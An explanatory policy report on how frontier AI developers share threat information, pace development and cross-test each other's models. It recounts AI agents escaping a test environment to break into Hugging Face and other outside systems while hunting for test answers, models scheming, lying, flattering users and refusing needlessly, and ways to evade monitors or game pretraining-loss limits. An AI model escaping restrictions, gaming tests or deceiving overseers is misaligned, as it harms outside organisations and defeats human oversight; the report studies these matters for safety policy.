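The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum describes it as enabling members to share, not requiring them to. A company could apparently sign it, read what the others send and contribute nothing. It would have some reason to do so, because writing a report takes an engineer's time and may reveal a weakness to competitors. But the agreement has only six members, so the others would probably notice and could start sending that company less.

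Companies also worry about intellectual property, because describing a flaw in a model may reveal how the model works. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all tied to safety or security. For example, a company that receives a jailbreak may use it to test its own models, strengthen its safeguards, train a model to resist it or plan its incident response. It may not use the information to make a better product.

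That limit is easy to apply to a jailbreak but harder with a capability. If A shares difficult biology questions that its newest model can answer, B may use them to test its own model. B could also train on them, and A couldn't easily find out. The Forum reports that it built legal and technical systems to keep the exchange secure, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it hasn't explained how they work.

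The Frontier Model Forum's progress update of February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, gives the fullest account of what the members exchanged. It mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The agreement's three categories list only problems, but the mention of safety protocols suggests that the members also shared at least some defences.

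The members also used the agreement to develop joint resources on dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a student or an attacker might ask. The resources include guidance on how a model should answer and data for testing whether it answers that way. They cover biology and hacking, where the examples could be dangerous, so the members could hardly have developed them in public. The Forum promised to share more about the resources later in the year, but none of the issue briefs it published by September was about them.

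The Forum plans to admit outsiders, beginning with a trial for other frontier developers. In May it described this as work in progress and named no new participants. It is also exploring exchanges with governments. More participants would bring more warnings but also more chances of a leak. If each company had a 2% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with six companies and 22% with twelve. The Forum could limit the danger by sending newcomers only some categories of information, since a leaked warning about a hacking group, for instance, does less damage than a leaked jailbreak that works.

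### What outsiders cannot check

The February update gives no figures. Outsiders don't know how many reports the members exchanged, whether all six contributed, or how long a warning took to arrive. They also don't know what happens to a member that misuses a rival's information or withholds its own. The Forum reports that the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but doesn't describe any of them.

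These gaps matter because the same update could describe a working exchange or a nearly empty one. If six companies each sent one old jailbreak, they could truthfully announce that they had shared vulnerabilities. In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page listed only three items about the agreement in 15 months: the original announcement, the progress update and the May brief.

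The Forum doesn't publish the warnings because they are confidential, but that is a poor reason not to count them. It could report each year how many warnings its members sent, how many members sent at least one, how long the typical warning took, and how many led a recipient to change something. If 50 of 60 warnings came from one company, the figures would show readers that the exchange depended heavily on that company without giving attackers anything useful. Other industries have gone further. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots since 1976 and publishes many of them with identifying details removed.

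### Sharing, reporting and response

Much of the May brief is about three activities that policymakers tend to confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange between organisations that want to learn from one another. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority, usually because a law requires it, after something has gone wrong. Incident response means stopping the damage and repairing it. The table adapts the brief's comparison and applies it to a case in which a developer's AI agents escape from a test.

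| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When** | Continuously | After an incident, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| **Who** | Developers, researchers, governments | A developer and an authority | The developer's own teams and those affected |
| **Purpose** | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
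| **After an escape** | Warn other developers to check their tests | Notify the authority | Stop the agents and help the victims |

If a law required developers to report every problem they discussed with each other, they would discuss fewer problems and everyone would learn less. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that taking part in an exchange shouldn't trigger a duty to report. It also wants laws to define incidents precisely and leave minor incidents and near misses to voluntary channels. Two days after the brief came out, at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum stated that it plays no part in mandatory reporting.

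The members have an interest in narrow reporting rules, but people outside the industry have made a similar argument. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, says the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they fear automatic punishment. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, in which a company sometimes finds a defect that neither its customers nor its regulator can see.

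Parker's comparison also shows the weakness of relying on companies to report near misses voluntarily. If only the company can see a defect, a regulator that depends on voluntary disclosure won't learn about whatever the company prefers not to discuss. The Forum's private exchange doesn't solve this, since a warning sent to five rivals doesn't reach the regulator or the public. A law could say that sharing information through the exchange doesn't itself trigger a duty to report, and still require developers to report specified near misses, such as an agent getting out of a test environment, whether or not they had told their rivals.

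### How other industries exchange attack data

American banks, power companies and other critical industries already exchange information about cyberattacks through sector-based information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), the first of which appeared in the late 1990s. A bank that detects an attack sends the technical details to the centre for financial firms, which can remove the bank's name and warn the others. Information sharing and analysis organisations (ISAOs), which a presidential order promoted in 2015, do similar work for groups that aren't tied to a single industry.

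| Channel | Who takes part | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAC | Companies in one critical industry | Attacks on that industry | Operating since the 1990s |
| ISAO | Any group with a common interest | Whatever the group chooses | Promoted since 2015 |
| FMF agreement | Six frontier developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities of frontier models | Operating since 2025 |
| AI-ISAC | Critical industries and government | Threats to them that involve AI | Proposed in 2025 |

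Anonymity protects the sender of a report less in a small group. The centre for financial firms has thousands of members, so an anonymous report reveals little about which bank the attackers hit. An FMF member that receives an anonymous report knows that one of five companies sent it, and the details may well show which. The rules on what a recipient may do with the information therefore matter more for AI developers than for banks.

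The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI equivalent, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It was meant mainly to spread warnings about AI threats among critical industries, so it would not have replaced the exchange of jailbreaks between developers. A year later, people in the field still saw a trusted exchange as something to build. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations. It ranked dedicated systems for sharing threats, incidents and lessons second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among the priorities identified.

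In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told Congress in June that relying on trusted relationships would be faster than setting up new institutions. He also asked the government to clarify when information a company volunteers might become public. Meserole runs one of the existing channels, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he is probably right about many warnings. For example, a water company that needs to know about AI-assisted attacks on water systems already has a centre it trusts.

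The existing centres are less suited to passing information between the two groups. If a developer finds that its new model can break into a common type of industrial equipment, the owners of that equipment need to know before the model comes out, but they aren't party to the FMF's agreement. In an open letter in August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked governments to coordinate cyber defence and share intelligence. According to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026), they also called on developers to provide funding, training and access to models, but didn't propose any amounts.

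### Adversarial distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. Adversarial distillation is doing this with another company's model, against that company's terms of service. It became a prominent issue in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model and OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had copied from OpenAI.

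In early 2026, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together against the copying of AI models. They were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect copying, identify who was responsible and stop them, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, an April Bloomberg story carried by Hindustan Times. The story relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

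An exchange would help developers find suspicious activity that is spread across several of them. Suppose each developer investigates any group of customers that sends it at least a million suspicious requests a month. If a group sends 600,000 to each of three developers, none of them will investigate it, even though it sends 1.8 million in total. The three can find it only by comparing what they see.

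The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) makes the safety argument that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, so the copy may be good at hacking or biology but have learned little about when to refuse. Developers also have a commercial reason to help protect their rivals, because a cheap copy of one developer's model takes customers from all of them. According to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year.

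The commercial loss is much easier to establish than the added danger. The Forum's brief explains how a copy could lack safeguards but doesn't measure how often this happens, and a company that distils a model can still add its own safety training. The American developers also haven't shown how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. Many Chinese models are free to download, so users can try to remove their safeguards, but this would be true however the developer had trained them. The added risk is probably that distillation brings dangerous abilities to freely available models sooner.

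The three rivals' cooperation on distillation is therefore weak evidence that they would cooperate on a safeguard that costs them money. In the payoff table, each gains by taking part even if the others contribute little, so the exchange hardly requires trust. The people and procedures used to share warnings about copying may still be useful later for sharing warnings about weapons.

Even here, uncertainty about antitrust law limited what the companies shared, according to Bloomberg's sources. That worry is more reasonable for distillation than for jailbreaks. The 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity covers technical data, while a report on distillation may identify a customer who is also a competitor. If three developers agreed to cut that customer off, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott. It would be safer to exchange only the technical signs of copying and let each company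 decide separately whom to block.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and the agents were looking for the test's answers, which they expected to find at Hugging Face. The incident shows what happens when information is urgent and the victim is outside the industry's private channel. The table shows who learned what and when, based on OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

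| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who was told |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet and an improvised message board, both against the rules | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how serious it was |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI responded to an outage that the agents had caused | JFrog, the maker of the affected software, about one flaw |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody, because OpenAI didn't know |
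| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent | The public; Hugging Face had also told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion | Hugging Face |
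| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day it began to suspect its own agents, and the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI published its first public statement a day later. In a 28 July update to that statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the owners of such services directly. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, joined METR in reviewing the agents' behaviour.

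The long delay came earlier, in the roughly six weeks between the first observation in late May and the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signs should have triggered an earlier response. No agreement with other companies could have prevented this delay, because a developer can't pass on a warning that its own leaders haven't understood.

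No public evidence shows that an industry channel played a part. In its account of its initial response, OpenAI names Hugging Face, JFrog, CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, but neither the FMF nor any rival developer. OpenAI may still have sent a private warning, since a confidential exchange might leave no public trace. But Hugging Face couldn't have received one through the agreement, because it isn't an FMF member.

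After learning of OpenAI's security incident, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident* reports that Anthropic announced this on 30 July and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. That was nine days after OpenAI's public statement, so the statement seems to have been enough to prompt Anthropic's review.

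If OpenAI had understood what its staff saw in late May and privately warned the other members, Anthropic could have begun its review almost two months earlier. An agent that evades its restrictions fits the agreement's third category, which includes model autonomy. The Forum's brief, published only two weeks before the late May signs, had recommended voluntarily sharing this kind of near miss. OpenAI has since written clearer rules for escalating such signs internally. The published outline of its new procedure includes notifying affected parties, but no step for warning other developers.

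Hugging Face also needed information from the developers. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and complained to the companies concerned. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. Developers could avoid the problem by approving likely victims in advance, since a company under attack has little time to apply for access.

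The episode led to a new industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, rather than a wider FMF agreement. The alliance lets its members share models, data and defensive tools that they can run themselves. According to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*, Nvidia and 36 other companies, including Microsoft and SpaceX, joined at the start, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not. The alliance therefore began without the companies whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

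Some later cases came to light without either channel. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Transluce, an outside evaluator, found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. It wasn't confident that the agents were OpenAI's, though their tactics resembled those of agents it had traced to the company. OpenAI then gave Canadian officials an initial briefing.

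Victims often hold evidence that developers lack. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue wrote that the company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Henrys in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*. With a known contact at each developer, Hugging Face could have asked all of them to check their records before it went public. That might have saved only a few days, but OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The Forum intends to open its exchange to other frontier developers first. Companies that host models and data would be a sensible next group, even if they received only threat warnings and a contact number.

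## Publishing research that asks every developer to act

A private warning helps a developer fix its own model, but other precautions do much less good unless every developer takes them. Researchers have used public papers to ask for some of these precautions. In July 2025, researchers from five rival companies asked developers to keep AI models' reasoning readable to people. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proposals for pacing AI development.

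A request of this kind needs four things if it is to change what companies do:

- A clear request, so that a developer can tell whether it has complied. "Publish this score with every new model" is clear, and "take monitoring seriously" is not.
- A measure that every developer can compute, without needing a rival's private data, and that means the same thing at each company.
- Signatories who can deliver. A scientist can promise to argue for a practice, but only the people who control training and releases can promise that the company will follow it.
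- A way to notice defection early enough for the other developers to respond.

A request that meets all four conditions may be enough to get developers to act in an assurance problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to penalize developers that ignore it.

### Asking developers to keep reasoning readable

Most leading models write out their intermediate steps before answering a hard question, in text that developers call the chain of thought. It is mostly in ordinary language, so a person or a second AI model can read it and look for signs of trouble. For example, an AI agent repairing a program that fails its tests might write that the quickest solution is to delete the tests. A monitor that reads this reasoning can stop the agent before it acts, but might miss the problem if it saw only the finished program.

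Developers could lose this advantage by changing how they train models, or by adopting designs in which a model reasons in numbers that people can't read. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore asked developers to consider how their decisions affect readability. They wanted developers to create standard tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and take the scores into account when training and releasing models. In a post introducing the paper, they said they hoped this would give researchers more time to study capable models and practise safety techniques while the problem was still fairly easy.

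Korbak and colleagues clearly ask developers to test and publish, but their request about decisions is unclear because they set no minimum score. A developer could weigh a loss of readability against a gain in performance, choose the performance, and still have done what they asked.

Of the paper's 41 authors, 24 worked for members of the Frontier Model Forum: 11 at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta and Amazon. Nobody from Microsoft signed. Another six worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the rest came mostly from non-profits, universities and smaller companies. Some authors were influential, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. But they signed as researchers, and listing an employer on a paper does not commit that employer. Authors can also change employers, as Korbak,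 Balesni and their co-author Jasmine Wang did when they later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in October 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, took up the subject six months after the paper. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a useful layer of defence but "not a silver bullet". The Forum noted that monitors had already caught models cheating on tasks and scheming, and it expected that models would still need written reasoning for long problems in the near future. Microsoft belongs to the Forum, so the brief extended support for monitoring beyond the companies whose staff had written the paper.

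Developers have made more progress on measurement. Google DeepMind researchers published an inexpensive method in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). A developer gives a published prompt to any capable language model, and the model grades a chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer).

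OpenAI built a larger set of tests. Its paper *Monitoring Monitorability* explains why a monitor's accuracy is a poor way to compare models. If an agent misbehaves in 5 of 100 runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time. OpenAI instead multiplies the share of bad runs the monitor catches by the share of good runs it clears. The monitor that never raises an alarm then scores 0, while one that catches 80% of the bad runs and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72.

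OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that monitors did far better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and answers. OpenAI also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Chinese models, all with full reasoning available to outsiders. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that newer models are becoming harder to monitor, and the UK AI Security Institute reported the same in December.

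*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers disclose four things: how natural a model's reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects what the model is doing, how often monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much it helps monitors to read the reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

When figures are missing, it is hard to notice that a developer has defected. If OpenAI's Astra model does have a design that makes its reasoning harder to see, the company adopted it even though six of its researchers had signed the paper, and the public learned of it through a suspected leak. The paper seems to have worked best where it asked for little. Testing a model takes little effort and helps the company that does it, while giving up a better design is a large sacrifice.

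### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Pachocki made a much bolder request the following year. In September, his essay *An Alien Mind* warned that the risks of AI-accelerated development were growing and that neither the industry nor governments were ready, according to Fortune (2026). On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he called for shared safety standards built around a common measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted developers to agree on a first limit to development and on what they must achieve before anyone exceeded it.

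The measure is perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. To test it, a developer uses text that the model has not seen and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. With *N* tokens, the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

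If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25%, its loss would be about 0.77. A lower loss means better predictions, and a model that was always certain and right would score 0.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI reached about 0.76, its model began to solve open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability given to the right token had by then risen from GPT-3.5's 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%.

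He named no limit, but suppose developers chose 0.70 and agreed not to go below it until a monitor could catch 95% of staged misbehaviour and clear 95% of honest runs. Developer A plans a model that should reach 0.73, so it can go ahead. Developer B expects its next model to reach 0.68. B can watch the loss fall during training and stop at 0.70, or work on the monitor first. The metric has a practical advantage here because the limit takes effect before the more capable model exists.

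Reuters noted that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). About a week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added that the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on whether people can monitor the models. They left enforcement and the role of governments open. They also pointed out that OpenAI had suspended training of its most capable models to work on safety, which hurt its competitive position. It did so without knowing whether other developers held to comparable standards, which is developer A's position in the assurance problem.

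Comparing scores between companies is harder than the formula suggests, because developers divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 400-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 76. If one developer divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their average losses are 0.76 and 0.63. If the minimum allowed loss were 0.70, only the second model would break the limit, even though it predicts the text no better than the first.

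Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring bits per byte instead, which gives both models in the example the same score of about 0.27. Developers would also need common test data, since OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft could report a directly comparable loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model only because it uses OpenAI's method of dividing text and had permission to use OpenAI's test set.

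A common test set would not stop a developer from manipulating its score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, so the first such token in the test makes its loss infinite. An auditor would spot this at once, but a developer could be subtler. If it made a model with a loss of 0.66 reserve a tenth of its probability for nonsense, the loss would rise to about 0.77, which would satisfy a rule requiring a loss of at least 0.70. The developer could undo the change after the test. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

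They also worry that a company at the limit could keep discovering better training methods without using them. Capabilities could then jump if the agreement broke down or someone stole the discoveries. In the payoff table, this means that *x*, the reward for being the only developer to skip the safeguard, grows the longer the limit lasts. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay provides more time and developers could amend a weak standard later, but they would prefer a version that also limited research into better training methods.

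### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve. The two companies use different data and units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of their curves. Even so, Pachocki had acknowledged that his figures would help competitors judge OpenAI's position, and two competitors responded with their own figures within a fortnight. Developers in an assurance problem would behave this way, though releasing a number is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

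Kaplan mainly objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. This stage can greatly improve the model's abilities while leaving the loss almost unchanged. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The last column applies a hypothetical limit of 0.89.

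| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Blocked |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

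These scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, which places models and tests on one scale, so that doing well on a hard test raises a model's score more than doing well on an easy one. The method can estimate a model's score even if the model has taken only some of the tests.

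Limiting pretraining could also push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this may be less safe, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, says Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fell as its base models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warned that these scores are hard to interpret because models have also become better at recognising tests.

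Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity leaves out gains from later training, as Mint's *Explained* records, and had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". He and Kaplan therefore disagree more about how central loss should be than about whether it is sufficient. Recent history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while its products improved enormously. But pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again, so a limit on loss would restrain more today than in 2024.

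Kaplan proposed several measures instead of one: a capability score taken after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also called for outside auditors inside each company and a delay before a developer uses a new frontier model to help build the next one.

If developers agreed that any model scoring 145 or more must pass the evasion tests and wait 60 days before working on its successor, the rule would apply to o3 but not GPT-4.5, which puts the two models in the right order. But a developer can measure this score only once the model is finished. By then it has already paid for the training and has the most to gain from reading the results leniently.

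A developer could keep the score below 145 by giving the model poor tools during the tests or leaving out the tests it does best on. Requiring the same tests and tools for everyone would help, but Anthropic's version of the index includes internal benchmarks that rivals can't run. A developer could also get around the waiting period by labeling capabilities research as safety research. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, but it exempts safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety.

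The same newsletter questions Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, since nobody outside the company had seen the original date. But Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month. The prospectus is better evidence than an essay because a false statement in it would carry legal risk. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also says in the prospectus that Amodei's call to slow down "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

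Auditors can see more than investors, but they can't always share it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to check such things in public. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible and will apply to almost any good measure of pace, so rivals would have to trust the auditor's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

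### Applying the test to the three requests

| | Readable reasoning | OpenAI's common limits | Anthropic's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear request** | Clear on testing and publishing, vague on decisions | Clear in form, but without a number or milestone | Clear on what to measure, but without thresholds |
| **Common measure** | Several methods, no agreed standard | Possible with shared data and units | Possible with shared tests and tools |
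| **Able to deliver** | Researchers, not companies | OpenAI's leaders, for OpenAI only | Anthropic's leaders, for Anthropic only |
| **Noticing defection** | Incomplete disclosures | Needs auditors and someone to settle disputes | Embedded auditors, subject to redaction |

The request to keep models' reasoning readable would be the easiest to fix. The Forum's members could choose one set of tests and publish the results for every new model. This would require little of them, and none would have a reason to wait for the others. They might then even be able to agree on a minimum score, though a developer with a faster but less readable design would have a strong incentive to oppose it.

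The proposals on pace have more powerful backers, but each backer can speak for only one company, and a shared limit on training also carries a serious antitrust risk. Suleyman supported OpenAI's transparency and promised to share Microsoft's progress, but that promise does not commit Microsoft to stop at a particular score. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under the White House accord. That discussion would at least involve people who can decide what their companies train. They could begin by giving one auditor each model's loss in bits per byte, its capability score and its results on the evasion tests. Sharing these figures would not slow anyone down, but without them a developer that agreed to a limit could not know whether its rivals had already passed it.

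## Testing each other's models and publishing the results

The scores a developer publishes usually come from tests it designed, ran and graded itself. In cross-testing, a competitor runs its own safety tests on the developer's model. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025, and each published its findings about the other's models.

### What a rival can add

A rival may have tests that the model's developer never thought of. Suppose a model has 100 faults and developer A's tests catch 80. If developer B's tests catch half of the rest, only 10 remain. But if B's tests are much the same as A's, B will find almost nothing new, however carefully it works. In Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue that no single team can explore every useful test.

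B also has less reason to overlook a fault. If A's safety team finds a serious problem a week before launch, it has to ask its own colleagues to delay their product. B's team doesn't face that pressure, though it may be tempted to exaggerate the faults it finds. And because B can run the same test on its own model, readers get a direct comparison. They can't get one from two system cards if the companies used different questions, tools and graders.

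The 2025 exercise seems to have confirmed known problems more than it uncovered new ones. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its models, but didn't identify any as surprising. Confirmation is still useful to outsiders, who would otherwise have to rely on the developer's own account.

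### The steps

The pilot shows what two developers have to settle.

1. They choose the models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which it believed represented OpenAI's most widely used models. It left out o3-pro because its test software couldn't run it. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.
2. They grant access. Both companies used the public API, the connection through which paying customers' software sends requests to a model. The results therefore describe the models, not ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can have extra instructions and filters.
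3. They relax some safeguards. A tester can't learn whether a model would refuse to help with a bomb if a separate filter blocks the question first. Each company loosened some of these outside filters for the other.
4. They agree on what to publish. It is best to do this before anyone has seen a result. Anthropic printed excerpts from its test conversations but removed the instructions for weapons and drugs. Neither company mentioned a right to veto the other's findings.
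5. They share drafts. The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.
6. They release the results. Both reports came out on 27 August 2025, less than two months after Anthropic finished testing.

### What the two companies found

Anthropic did much of its testing with an AI agent built on Claude, which played users in invented situations. Another copy of Claude graded the conversations and was usually not told which model it was grading. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Anthropic also used staged scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or secretly sabotage a task.

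OpenAI tested whether models follow their instructions under pressure and resist jailbreaks, and whether they invent facts or scheme. For the scheming tests, it worked with Apollo Research to design 13 scenarios and ran each 100 times. In one scenario, an agent can get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it.

| Test | Run by | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
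| Help with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; o3 was cautious | Opus 4 resisted more than the GPT models; Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3 |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | o3: about 4% of conversations | Sonnet 4: under 1% |
| Flattery | Anthropic | A problem for all but o3 | A problem for both |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | o3: perfect score | Both: perfect score |
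| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher | Slightly lower, mostly because of grading errors |
| Invented facts | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini seldom refused and made more errors | Refused up to 70% of questions and made few errors |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 did well, o4-mini badly | Sonnet 4 did well, Opus 4 with reasoning badly |

Anthropic found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". But when the operator's instructions encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would help a simulated user shop for nuclear materials or plan an attack on a sporting event, often after a simple request. All the models sometimes flattered users to the point of endorsing delusions. Even o3, the best of them, went along with a simulated cancer patient's belief that their oncologist was poisoning them.

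OpenAI told the models to act as maths tutors and not give away answers, then tried to persuade them to break that rule. It found that a calm lie worked better than an elaborate one. No model gave in when told it had won "Tutor of the Month", but all except one did when a user claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating its teaching. In the scheming tests, o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 tended to avoid words for deception even as it misled people. This difference matters for efforts to detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

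### Limits that both companies admitted

Anthropic and OpenAI both warned against precise comparisons because each had built its tests around its own models, which could help or hurt the other's. Anthropic sent tool commands as plain text, a format it had designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic thought this complicated its tests of deception but not those of flattery or misuse. It also couldn't use any test that required OpenAI's private reasoning text.

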